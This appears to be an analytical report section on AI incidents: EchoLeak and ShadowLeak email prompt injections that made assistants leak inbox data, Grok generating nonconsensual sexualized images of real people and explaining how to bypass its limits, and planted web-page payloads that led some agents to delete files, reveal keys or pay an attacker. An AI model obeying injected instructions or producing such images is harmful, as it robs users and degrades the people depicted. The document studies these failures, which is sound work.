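EchoLeak is not known to have harmed anyone. Microsoft said that it fixed the product before the flaw affected any customers, and its advisory reported no exploitation outside the researchers' work, according to SC Media. Reddy and Gujral, who say that the private report to Microsoft prevented harm, call EchoLeak the first real-world exploit of its kind. "Real-world" is a fair description of the product, but the only thefts on record are the researchers' own demonstrations.

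The absence of known victims is reassuring but not conclusive, because such a theft leaves little for the victim to notice, and the email told Copilot not to mention it. In a related attack called ShadowLeak, researchers hid an instruction in an email that made ChatGPT's Deep Research agent collect data from a Gmail inbox and send it out. The agent ran on OpenAI's servers, so the request might not have appeared in the records of the victim's browser or employer. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025, about two months after researchers reported it, and there is no public evidence of victims there either.

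### Grok's image editing

xAI gave all users access to Grok's image generation and editing in December 2025, according to a lawsuit by the state of Virginia that Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* describes. A short text request was enough to alter a photograph of a real person, and many users asked Grok to undress people or put them in sexual poses. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok generated and posted about three million sexualized images on X between 29 December and 8 January. About 23,000 of them appeared to depict children.

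The people in the photographs had not agreed to such images, so the users were not entitled to them. When a user simply asked and Grok complied, this was plain over-compliance. But the company, which SpaceX bought in February 2026 and renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence in October, in effect calls the requests jailbreaks. In its reply to the lawsuits, reported by Gantert (2026) in *Virginia, Oregon Sue SpaceX Over Grok’s ‘Spicy Mode’ And Sexual Deepfakes*, it says that people deliberately broke its terms of service and worked around its safeguards.

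Some of Grok's harmful outputs probably did come from jailbreaks. But NDTV's *Virginia, Oregon Sue Musk's SpaceX* reports that Reuters found in early February that Grok still produced sexualized images when users said outright that the people shown did not consent. A jailbreak normally hides or excuses what makes a request harmful, while these requests stated it. Virginia's investigators also say that Grok sometimes told users how to get around its own restrictions, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Sued Over Alleged Grok Profits*. Over-compliance therefore explains at least some of the outputs better than jailbreaking does.

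The lawsuits attribute the images to permissive design. xAI marketed a "spicy mode", which Virginia says the company built to produce nudity. The complaint also says that Grok's published system prompt told it to "assume good intent" and not to infer from certain words that someone was underage, and that the prompt set few limits on sexual content. Assuming good intent is reasonable when a question about poisons might come from a novelist, but much less so when a user asks Grok to undress a stranger in a photograph, because the user's good intentions do not mean the stranger has consented.

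xAI introduced its restrictions in stages. The table sets them against what reporters and Virginia say remained possible.

| When | Restriction | What remained possible |
|---|---|---|
| Early January 2026 | Only paying subscribers could generate or edit images | Subscribers could still make sexualized images, Virginia alleges |
| 14 January 2026 | No editing of real people into revealing clothing, and no new images of them in it where the law forbids this | Reuters still obtained sexualized images in February, and Virginia alleges that Grok's separate app and website still made them |
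| By October 2026 | No pornographic content for UK users of the separate Grok chatbot | Not yet known |

Limiting the tool to subscribers did not restrict what it would produce. The January announcement addressed the content itself, and Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act* quotes its wording about bikinis and underwear. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that Wired still found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and a US politician on Grok's website in June. Guides to getting round the restrictions were circulating publicly by then, so jailbreaks may well have produced some of the later images.

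As of early December 2026, the main legal proceedings are still open. Ofcom, the UK's media regulator, began a formal investigation of X on 12 January. In October it began deciding whether X met its duties to protect people from illegal content, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content*. It can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue.

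The European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. The Commission has not yet announced a decision. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) points out that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok. She doubts that Europe needs new rules more than it needs to enforce existing ones. An EU ban on AI tools for making sexual images of identifiable people without their consent took effect at the start of December.

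In late November, Virginia and Oregon became the first US states to sue. They accuse the companies of misleading users about Grok's safety, in violation of consumer protection law. The companies also face more than a dozen private lawsuits. In September, a judge in California refused to transfer a proposed class action to Texas or put it on hold. In the UK, MP Jess Asato is suing over images of herself, and the company argues that obviously fictitious images cannot breach anyone's privacy.

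xAI has gone to court as well. In July it sued to block a Minnesota law that allows penalties of up to $500,000 for each unlawful use of such a tool. The same month it sued a man who, it says, used Grok to make sexualized images of adults and children, as Moon (2026) reports in *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*. A user's guilt would not settle whether the product was too permissive, since both can share responsibility for the same image.

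The evidence that Grok made large numbers of these images is strong, because many of them were public. The figure of three million is an estimate, and the allegations about xAI's intent have not yet been tested at trial.

### Attack text on live web pages

Nobody is known to have used EchoLeak for theft, but people do plant instructions for AI agents on the open web. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* summarizes ten examples that the security company Forcepoint described in April 2026. Some were almost harmless, such as an instruction not to answer questions about the page and another to credit a particular consultant and recommend his services. Others were meant to make an agent delete files, reveal secret keys or send $5,000 through PayPal.

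Forcepoint called the payment text a weapon ready for use because it gave an exact amount and full instructions. Those details are good evidence of what the text's author wanted, but they don't show that any agent ever paid. A planted page succeeds only if an agent opens it, the hidden text reaches the model, and the model obeys. The agent also needs a tool that can do the damage, and the attack fails if a safeguard or user stops it.

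The number of planted pages is therefore a poor guide to the number of victims. Suppose agents open one page 10,000 times. If 2% of those agents can make payments, 5% of that group obey the page, and safeguards stop half of the attempted payments, the attacker receives five payments. If none of the agents can make payments, the attacker receives nothing from the same page. These figures are invented, and no published count of real visits is available.

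Zscaler, another security company, went further in July 2026 by testing models against pages it had found. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes two campaigns in which attackers had raised their sites' search rankings so that agents were more likely to find them.

One site posed as documentation for a programming library. It said that agents had to buy a $3 licence key to fix an error, and directed the payment to the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet. Zscaler built its own agent and ran it against the sites with 26 models, four of which (about 15%) made the payment. This is not an attack success rate for agents in general, because some models have far more users than others and many agents cannot pay for anything. The attacker also used the site to try to cheat human programmers, and the false licence claim would be ordinary fraud if a person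 believed it. The claim resembles the false approvals that Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian describe more than a crude order to ignore previous instructions.

The other site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and contained hidden text instructing agents to treat it as the official site. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both judged the fake site legitimate when they had nothing to compare it with. When Zscaler supplied the genuine site as a reference, no model was fooled. The test was small and Zscaler sells security products, but the result is consistent with the argument that an agent can avoid such deceptions if it has a trusted way to check the claim.

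Both companies' findings are evidence that attackers consider AI agents worth targeting, but they may misrepresent the attackers' methods. Forcepoint lists stock phrases that are common triggers in injected text, including orders to ignore earlier instructions. A search for those phrases will find crude attacks more easily than a plausible page with no suspicious wording.

### Rates and comparisons

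None of these cases gives a failure rate, because none includes a count of the occasions on which nothing went wrong. The estimate of three million images over 11 days, or about 270,000 a day, leaves out the requests that Grok refused. If users made four million such requests, Grok granted 75% of them, but if they made 30 million, it granted 10%. Both would be serious failures, but a 75% rate would mean that the product had almost no limits, while a 10% rate would mean that too many requests got past the limits it had.

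The four cases also don't establish whether over-compliance is more common than prompt injection, although three of them mainly involve over-compliance. Grok posted its replies and images in public, where anyone could take a screenshot, and ChatGPT's users could see the flattery. But the victim of a successful injection may see only an ordinary-looking summary and have no reason to complain. Security researchers find such flaws by looking for them, usually before there are known victims, so press reports probably undercount injections more than they do over-compliance.

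It is just as hard to know what would have happened otherwise. Restoring the old GPT-4o allows a fairly direct comparison, since the same product behaved differently with and without the update. xAI's tests allow a similar comparison for Grok's three prompt lines, though without numbers. There is no such comparison for the images. While xAI was tightening its rules, publicity may have drawn in new users and regulators may have frightened others away, so a change in the number of images would not isolate the effect of the rules. Some users whom Grok refused would have turned to specialized "nudify" tools, but those tools do not post their results as replies on a large social network. A stricter Grok might therefore have prevented much of the public humiliation even if it had prevented fewer of the images.
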